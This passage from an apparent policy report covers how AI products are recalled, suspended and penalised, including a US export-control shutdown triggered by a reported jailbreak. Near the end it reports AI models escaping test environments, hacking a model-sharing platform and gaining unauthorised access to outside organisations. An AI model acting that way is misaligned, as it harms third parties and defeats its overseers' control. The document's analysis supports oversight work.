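US vehicle law has the longest record of recalls involving AI. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, tell owners and provide a free remedy. Dealers may not deliver affected new vehicles until they are fixed. Owners can usually keep driving, and the remedy for software is often a remote update.

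Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 driverless taxis. Two of them had hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in December 2023, because the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move while a tow truck was pulling it at an angle. Waymo had finished fixing the software across its fleet on 12 January, a month before it announced the recall.

Unlike an ordinary software update, a legal recall carried out by remote update gives the public a description of the defect and lets the regulator check the remedy. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" "just flat wrong" for a remote update, and it does mislead people who imagine cars going back to the factory.

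Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 shows why it matters to check that a remedy works. NHTSA had found that Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla sent out an update with more warnings and controls. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing later crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

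Waymo faced a similar problem with school buses, which its vehicles sometimes passed illegally while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such cases by early December 2025, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils. Waymo declined and filed a recall with a software remedy. A suspension limited to those hours would have protected the children with much less disruption than taking the whole fleet off the road, but US recall law did not require Waymo to accept one while it worked on the fix.

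### When a product may return

A rule that keeps a product suspended "until the risk is resolved" is easy to apply to a faulty brake but much harder to apply to a chatbot, because no amount of testing can show that a model will never repeat a harmful answer. There are at least three ways to decide when a suspended chatbot can return.

The Scholars' Draft refers to risks being removed, which is most naturally read to mean that a company can resume service only once the risk is gone. This works for an ordinary bug or a leaked password. For jailbreaks, a company would in practice have to redefine the risk, for example as one known method of attack, and could then resume service while a slightly different attack still worked.

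**The risk is below an agreed level.** The AI Act comes closest to this test, since a system that complies again has only acceptable remaining risk. If a provider has decided that an attack may succeed in at most one attempt in 1,000, then about 3,000 independent attempts without a success after a fix would support the claim that the system meets that level, with 95% confidence. The test is unreliable if the level is badly chosen, and a provider that chooses it during a suspension has an incentive to be lenient because it loses money every day it stays offline. The provider should therefore choose the level before anything goes wrong, or let someone else choose it.

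**The product is no worse than its competitors.** This test takes account of what users will do while the product is unavailable. For example, a medical chatbot might give dangerous advice in 0.5% of a million conversations, or 5,000 times. If the provider takes it offline and 70% of those conversations move to a rival that gives dangerous advice in 0.8% of them, users will get 5,600 dangerous answers, 600 more than without the suspension. But if every product on the market is dangerous, this test allows all of them to stay.

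Comparing average safety records can also hide a specific defect. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, found that Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That is a strong reason not to ban the cars, but it does not excuse passing a stopped school bus, and US law treats such a defect separately.

An agreed level is the most workable test for resuming, and the comparison is useful for checking whether a full suspension would help. A provider might also restore the product gradually, starting without the faulty feature or with a small share of users, and watch the results before going further. None of the enacted laws in the table sets out such a procedure.

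### Published weights

A developer cannot recall a model's trained parameters, or weights, after publishing them, because anyone with a copy of the files can run them offline and pass them on. Releasing a safer version does not replace the old copies, and users can often remove a model's safeguards with a little more training.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already uploaded copies, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test, But Now It's Everywhere* (2024).

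The developer can still stop distributing the files, ask hosting platforms to remove them, publish a warning and release a corrected version. Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies can switch to the new version. Warning the largest hosts first may protect most users quickly, though it will not stop a criminal who has kept a copy from using it.

The legal duties depend on how the developer supplied the model:

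- Article 20 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems even if they are free and open-source. It does not apply to a model on its own. Because the Act defines a recall by its aim, a provider could carry one out without retrieving every copy.
- Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies to commercial products. Organisations that only support free software, which the Act calls stewards, need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but have no duty to withdraw or recall.
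- The new EU ban on systems that produce sexual abuse images requires providers to correct known misuse, but only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. In the recitals, the European Union suggests that providers with effective control over a system, for instance through a web interface, could track cases of misuse.

This last rule is realistic, but it imposes the lightest duties on a provider after the kind of release that does the most lasting damage. Any stricter duty would have to apply before publication.

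### Stricter checks before an open release

The argument for stricter checks before an open release is that mistakes can last longer. As an invented example, suppose a fault leads to 200 harmful uses a day. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the fault in five days, there will be 1,000 harmful uses. If the weights are public and a tenth of the harmful use continues for three years, there will be about 22,000. The same test result might therefore justify a hosted release but not an open one.

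OpenAI accepted this reasoning when it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Before the release in August, the company trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version was less capable than o3, a model OpenAI already offered as a hosted service. This is only partly reassuring, because o3 had safeguards and monitoring that someone running a private copy of gpt-oss can avoid.

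Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering is only a partial defence.

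Opponents of stricter checks argue that an open model's risks should be compared with what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies of misuse had not shown how much open models added to the risk from existing tools such as web search. Open weights also let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission and let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers. Costly checks could mean that only the richest companies release open models, and they would not bind developers in other countries.

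The argument that publishing a model adds little risk is weakest for the most capable models, whose abilities may not be available anywhere else, and much stronger for a small model that resembles dozens already in circulation. Checks that become stricter as a model's dangerous capabilities increase would account for this difference. A developer could also offer a powerful model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights, to find many of its faults while it can still correct them. It would still need to test the model with hostile further training, because the hosted period would not reveal what people can do once they have the weights.

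### People who depend on the product

Open weights protect users from the risk that a provider may suddenly withdraw a hosted product. If a hospital has reduced its night staff because software sorts urgent scans, switching off the software may delay treatment. Withdrawing a model built into a thousand other products can interrupt all of them at once.

The harm can also be emotional. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) examines an earlier case, in which the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. Users felt that their companion had become someone else, and many mourned it. The reaction to GPT-4o is awkward for safety law because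 people had become attached to a model that OpenAI had already had to correct for flattering them. Their distress was real, but it resulted partly from the behaviour that made the product risky.

Notice helps in both kinds of case. China's rules on companion services require a provider to tell users before it ends a service or, if it cannot warn them beforehand, to publish a notice promptly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer to tell authorities and, as far as possible, users before it goes out of business. American families had no such protection in December 2024, when the company Embodied announced that it was running out of money and that Moxie, its $799 robot companion for children, would stop working without its servers.

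Advance notice is impossible when the danger is immediate, so users also need a fallback. A hospital can keep enough trained staff to read urgent scans without the system, and a provider can keep the previous version ready to run. Article 20 of the AI Act does not require the provider to offer deployers a substitute, so a business that relies on a high-risk system will have to negotiate one in its contract. It should also check that the substitute runs on a different model, since a fault acquired in training may affect both products.

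## When an authority may order a product off the market

Some providers will not recognise that their product is dangerous or will refuse to stop supplying it. EU law lets national authorities order AI systems off the market and gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. Since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has also had wider powers over AI systems. By early December 2026 no authority had announced a withdrawal or recall under these rules. The United States has no AI safety statute that allows such an order, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force two of the most capable models offline.

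### National authorities under Article 79

Article 79 of the AI Act applies when a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to consider that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. The provider must cooperate.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days.
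3. The provider must take the corrective action everywhere in the EU, not only in the country that gave the order.
4. If the provider does too little in time, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the notification. For practices that the Act forbids outright, the periods are 30 and 60 days.

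The provider's right to be heard comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state its exact reasons and give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before it imposes a measure. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The process is slow unless there is an emergency. Suppose an authority finds that a recruitment tool discriminates. If it gives the firm 10 working days to comment and then 15 to correct the tool, employers could keep using the tool for another five weeks before a national ban. The evaluation that leads to the finding has no time limit.

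An authority can also require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Until the high-risk rules apply, authorities can mainly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

### The Commission's power over models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able under Article 93 to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls them requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

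Oddly, the article sets a stricter condition for requesting risk reduction than for the more severe step of a withdrawal or recall. The Commission can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for either, since EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate.

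The Commission must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. As under Article 79, the provider has at least 10 working days to comment, except in emergencies. Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide or for the provider to comply.

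The Commission is still at an early stage: the AI Office's requests for information in August were a long way from a recall.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

The European Union's 2026 amendments set out how the AI Office may act against the systems it supervises, mainly those developed by the same company as their underlying model. National authorities still supervise AI in most regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

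The Office can open an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint, when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It must then send the provider its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The provider can reply, offer binding commitments and see the Office's file on terms that protect business secrets. If the Office still finds a breach, it publishes a decision ordering the provider to comply within "a reasonable period".

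The Office must notify the authority of each affected country before it withdraws, recalls or restricts a system. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

According to the recitals, the Office can also use the general corrective powers in EU market surveillance law, which include ordering an immediate withdrawal or recall. In an emergency, it could probably use them before hearing the provider, but no case has tested this.

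### A shutdown through export controls

Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards to block this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive use. The think tank CEPA notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

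On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

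The immediate cause of the government's action was a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

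Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another official, who instead told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. The conditions for ending the lockdown would depend on which reason applied. Anthropic could address a jailbreak with a new filter and concerns about its attitude with promises, but it could do little about the government's defences.

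In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

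The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details in the first call and only demanded that it take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

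Anthropic has given more evidence on the technical question, since it named the models it used and others could repeat the tests. A security researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also thought the Amazon testers had asked only what defenders normally ask. But the government had reason to worry about more than the examples in the report. A bypass that works on minor tasks might work on serious ones with more effort, and Anthropic itself said the model behind the safeguards was exceptionally good at cyberattacks.

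### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. For this letter, Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

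Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for this concern, but the law firm found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote access to software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

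Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the Commerce Department could make. Foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

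Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal case. He suggested that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. But he wrote before the letter became public, and the letter restricted whole models rather than particular kinds of answer.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes.

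### How the two models returned

On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce credited "significant progress" in the company's talks with the government. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

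*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The US Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

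Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, the reason the models had to go offline is harder to see.

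While the models were still unavailable, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, testified in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI's part of the department.

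The order was based on export law, which controls where technology goes rather than whether it is safe, so its terms were poorly suited to a safety problem. If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using it, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used it to repair the safeguards. Export law also set no acceptable level of risk, so Anthropic had to negotiate the product's return.

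The order has also changed the government's voluntary system for reviewing new models. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to share models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a formal order.

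### Orders under privacy, communications and vehicle laws

Other authorities have also had to use laws written for different purposes. Only the Cruise order, described below, was issued under rules for deciding whether an AI product was safe enough to operate.

| Product and authority | Legal basis | Length | Conditions for return | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority | GDPR: urgent limit on processing personal data | About four weeks, to 28 April 2023 | Clearer privacy information, a way to object to use of data for training, age checks | None on the block; a Rome court annulled a later fine in March 2026 |
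| DeepSeek, Italy's data protection authority | GDPR, as above | Since 30 January 2025; no announced end | Compliance with EU privacy law, which the company said did not apply to it | None known |
| DeepSeek, South Korea's privacy commission | Privacy law; the company accepted a recommendation | About ten weeks, to 28 April 2025; new downloads only | Revised privacy policy and changes to data transfers | None known |
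| Grok, Indonesia | Rules on online services and prohibited content | About three weeks, to 1 February 2026 | Written commitments on safeguards, with continued monitoring | None known |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications law | 12 days, to 23 January 2026 | Additional safeguards | None known |
| Cruise driverless cars, California's Department of Motor Vehicles | State rules on permits for autonomous vehicles | From 24 October 2023; Cruise never got its driverless permits back | Proof that it had corrected the problems | None known |

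As in the Fable 5 case, the company's response to Italy's ChatGPT order went further than the order required. The order restricted only the processing of Italian users' data, but OpenAI cut off everyone in the country. The Italian authority was much clearer about how the service could return. Twelve days after the order, it published a list of measures for OpenAI to take by 30 April, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

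People can get round a national block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Italians' use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose at the same time. A determined attacker would presumably use such tools too, so a national block is better at protecting ordinary users' data than at stopping misuse.

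DeepSeek, a Chinese company, told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but other companies could still host its models because DeepSeek had published their weights. The South Korean commission and DeepSeek agreed on a narrower measure that let people who already had the app keep using it while the company changed its privacy practices.

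Indonesia and Malaysia blocked all of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people had used one of its functions to make sexual images of real people, some of them children. The Philippines also blocked it briefly. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court issued a narrower order, requiring xAI to stop Grok from producing such images of people in the Netherlands, with a penalty for each day it failed to comply. In the EU, the AI Act's new ban on systems that produce such images now provides a direct legal basis for action. The AI Office would enforce the ban against Grok because xAI built both the chatbot and its model, and because Grok is part of X, one of the largest platforms.

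California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The department concluded that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver, which was easy to do because the state issued separate permits for driverless operation. The suspension had no end date. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

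### The blocking powers in US bills

The three main federal proposals, which Transformer compared, differ in how they would block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act** would let the government refuse approval for a release. A refusal would not interrupt anyone's work, because no customer would have the model yet.
- **The SAFE AI Act draft** would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, so officials could intervene during development.
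- **The FRONTIER Act** would allow blocking without binding federal safety standards, so developers might have trouble predicting what would lead to a block.

The Fable 5 order seems to have influenced this debate. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who both signed the June letter to Commerce, helped introduce the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A third signatory, Ted Lieu, sponsored a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported the bill the same day.

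Senate negotiators were working on another version in September, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would let the federal government block the release of certain advanced models, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Unlike the three main proposals, it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

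Approval before release would not have dealt with the Fable 5 problem, because Amazon reported the jailbreak only after the model was on sale. A government that wants to respond to such discoveries also needs the power to suspend released models.

### Speed, evidence and political misuse

Authorities may need the power to act fast because an attacker who has found a serious jailbreak can use it within minutes and can share it. If the government had followed the EU's ordinary procedure and given Anthropic 10 working days to comment from 12 June, the comment period would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce began to ease the controls. Fable 5 would have stayed online for most of the time it was actually offline. That would have been reckless if the government was right about the danger, but it would have spared Anthropic's customers an unnecessary shutdown if the company was right.

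Officials will often have to decide whether to suspend a model before they know whether it is dangerous. Suppose a suspension costs users $20 million a day, and a dangerous model left online would cause $400 million of damage a day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5%. A single credible report might be enough to put the chance above 5% on the first day. If a week of tests then lowers it to 2%, the suspension should end. Weak evidence can therefore justify an immediate order, but only if somebody keeps testing the model and has the authority to lift the order.

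The tests also need a common standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one that would score a jailbreak on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. This would have helped in June, when the two sides could not agree on whether the jailbreak was serious. But the companies drafting the standard have an interest in lenient scores. Also, if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already on sale, their jailbreaks will not score highly on the first point, even after several releases have added up to a large increase in danger.

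Due process matters more when the official giving the order may have other motives. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic after labelling it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. For these reasons, critics in Transformer and at CEPA raised the possibility of political misuse.

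There is also evidence on the other side. The warning came from an investor with a stake in Anthropic's success, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, and it lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect either a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response. He rejected some European politicians' view that it was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The public evidence does not show the government's motive.

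The motive for an order matters less when the procedure is good. An authority could suspend a model immediately for a few days, provided it gives the developer its evidence, has independent experts test the claim, and applies the same test to comparable models. The order would lapse unless the authority could defend it in court. The EU's emergency procedure is fairly close to this. It requires reasons, an early hearing and a prompt review, but the order does not lapse automatically.

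The EU also faces political pressure. The AI Act requires national market surveillance authorities to act independently, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. An order against a large American model would be a diplomatic matter as well as a technical one, which could make the Commission slower to act even when the evidence is good.

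## Penalties, liability and evidence of compliance

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Commission has had the power to impose its fines since August 2026 but has not yet used it. New EU liability rules will also help people injured by a product sue its supplier, even if the supplier followed every safety law. The rules cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

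### Maximum fines and who imposes them

In the EU, the maximum penalty is normally the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows the maximum under each law for a firm with an annual turnover of €10 billion, using approximate exchange rates.

| Law | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Firm with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, forbidden practices | €35 million or 7% | National authorities; the AI Office for systems it supervises | €700 million |
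| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | As above | €300 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission, through the AI Office | €300 million |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | €15 million or 2.5% | National market surveillance authorities | €250 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | €0.9 million per violation |
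| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general | €0.9 million, then €2.6 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's; $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement | Attorney general; emergency management agency for the daily penalty | Similar to California's |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | Ministry of Science and ICT | Under €20,000 |
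| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | Internet regulator and other agencies | About €1.25 million |

Several of these fines are not yet in force. Those for high-risk systems, and those in New York and Illinois, start only when the duties themselves do. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026, but they cannot be fined under the Act for missing that deadline until its article on fines applies on 11 December 2027.

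The Commission can already use all its powers over general-purpose models, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), but national enforcement is less advanced. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

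New York's maximum penalty used to be much higher. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In South Korea, the ministry can fine a company for skipping the risk assessment in Article 32 only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year. China's Interim Measures on generative AI set no fines and refer to other statutes, mainly the Cybersecurity Law. That law's maximum fine of 10 million yuan applies only to the worst outcomes, such as critical infrastructure losing its main function. Chinese regulators can also suspend a service, which may deter a large company more than a fine.

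### Fines compared with the cost of delay

Suppose, for illustration, that the €10 billion firm expects a new model to earn €2 million in profit a day. If the firm delays release by four weeks for further tests, it gives up €56 million in profit, assuming it never recovers the lost sales.

| Maximum fine | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (€300 million) | 150 days |
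| Cyber Resilience Act (€250 million) | 125 days |
| China, Cybersecurity Law (€1.25 million) | 15 hours |
| California SB 53, one violation (€0.9 million) | 11 hours |
| South Korea (€18,000) | 13 minutes |

A firm that cared only about money would skip the tests if it thought the chance of the EU's maximum fine was below about 19% (56 ÷ 300). In California, it would save money by skipping them even if one maximum fine were certain, because the state would have to prove about 62 violations before the fines matched the cost of the delay.

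Besides fines, a firm risks lawsuits and lost customers, and in the EU the Commission can have the model withdrawn. A four-week withdrawal would cost this firm as much as the four weeks of tests, even without a fine. However, EU authorities must set fines in proportion to the breach, so most will be well below the maximum.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people who have been hurt claim compensation, which fines do not give them. It replaces a 1985 directive written for physical goods, and it explicitly covers software, including AI systems. This includes software that runs on the supplier's servers, so a chatbot available only in a browser can fall under the directive even though the Cyber Resilience Act generally excludes it. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

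The person suing must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data they use only for work. The directive sets no ceiling on compensation.

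The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A parent wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool would therefore have to rely on discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

**Missing security updates.** A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect is a missing update that the product needed to stay safe and that the manufacturer could have supplied. Suppose a company sells a home robot in January 2027 and learns two years later that attackers can take control of it. The company releases no patch, and an attacker makes the robot knock someone down the stairs. The company cannot escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe when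 it was sold. It would have a much better defence if it had released a patch that the owner never installed.

**Presumed defects.** Courts must presume that a product is defective if any of the following is true:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
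- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The claimant must still show that the defect or the link is likely. This rule may matter most for AI, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

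The second presumption connects liability to the safety duties. A manufacturer that neglects security updates risks a fine under the Cyber Resilience Act and makes an injured customer's case against it easier to win.

Compliance does not protect the company in the same way, because the court judges how safe the product was, not whether the company followed the required procedures. A company has a complete defence only if the law required the feature that made the product defective. For example, the robot's maker may lawfully end security support after five years, but a victim can normally sue until ten years after the robot went on sale. If an attack happens in the seventh year, the court must decide whether people could still expect updates. A provider's judgement that a high-risk system's remaining risk is acceptable also does not bind the court.

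Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This argument will be hard to make about jailbreaks, since every developer knows they exist, but it may work for a kind of failure that no researcher had described.

A downstream firm that substantially modifies a model can become liable as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm should become the manufacturer of a model under the directive exactly when it becomes the model's provider under the AI Act. The original developer would then usually remain liable for the original model, since few firms modify a model enough to become its provider. The downstream firm would still be liable for the finished product it sells.

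Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### The EU's first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in August 2026, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, and that the Office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers.

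The first serious cases both arose during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

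OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One of its questions to providers is whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. Citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission might open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

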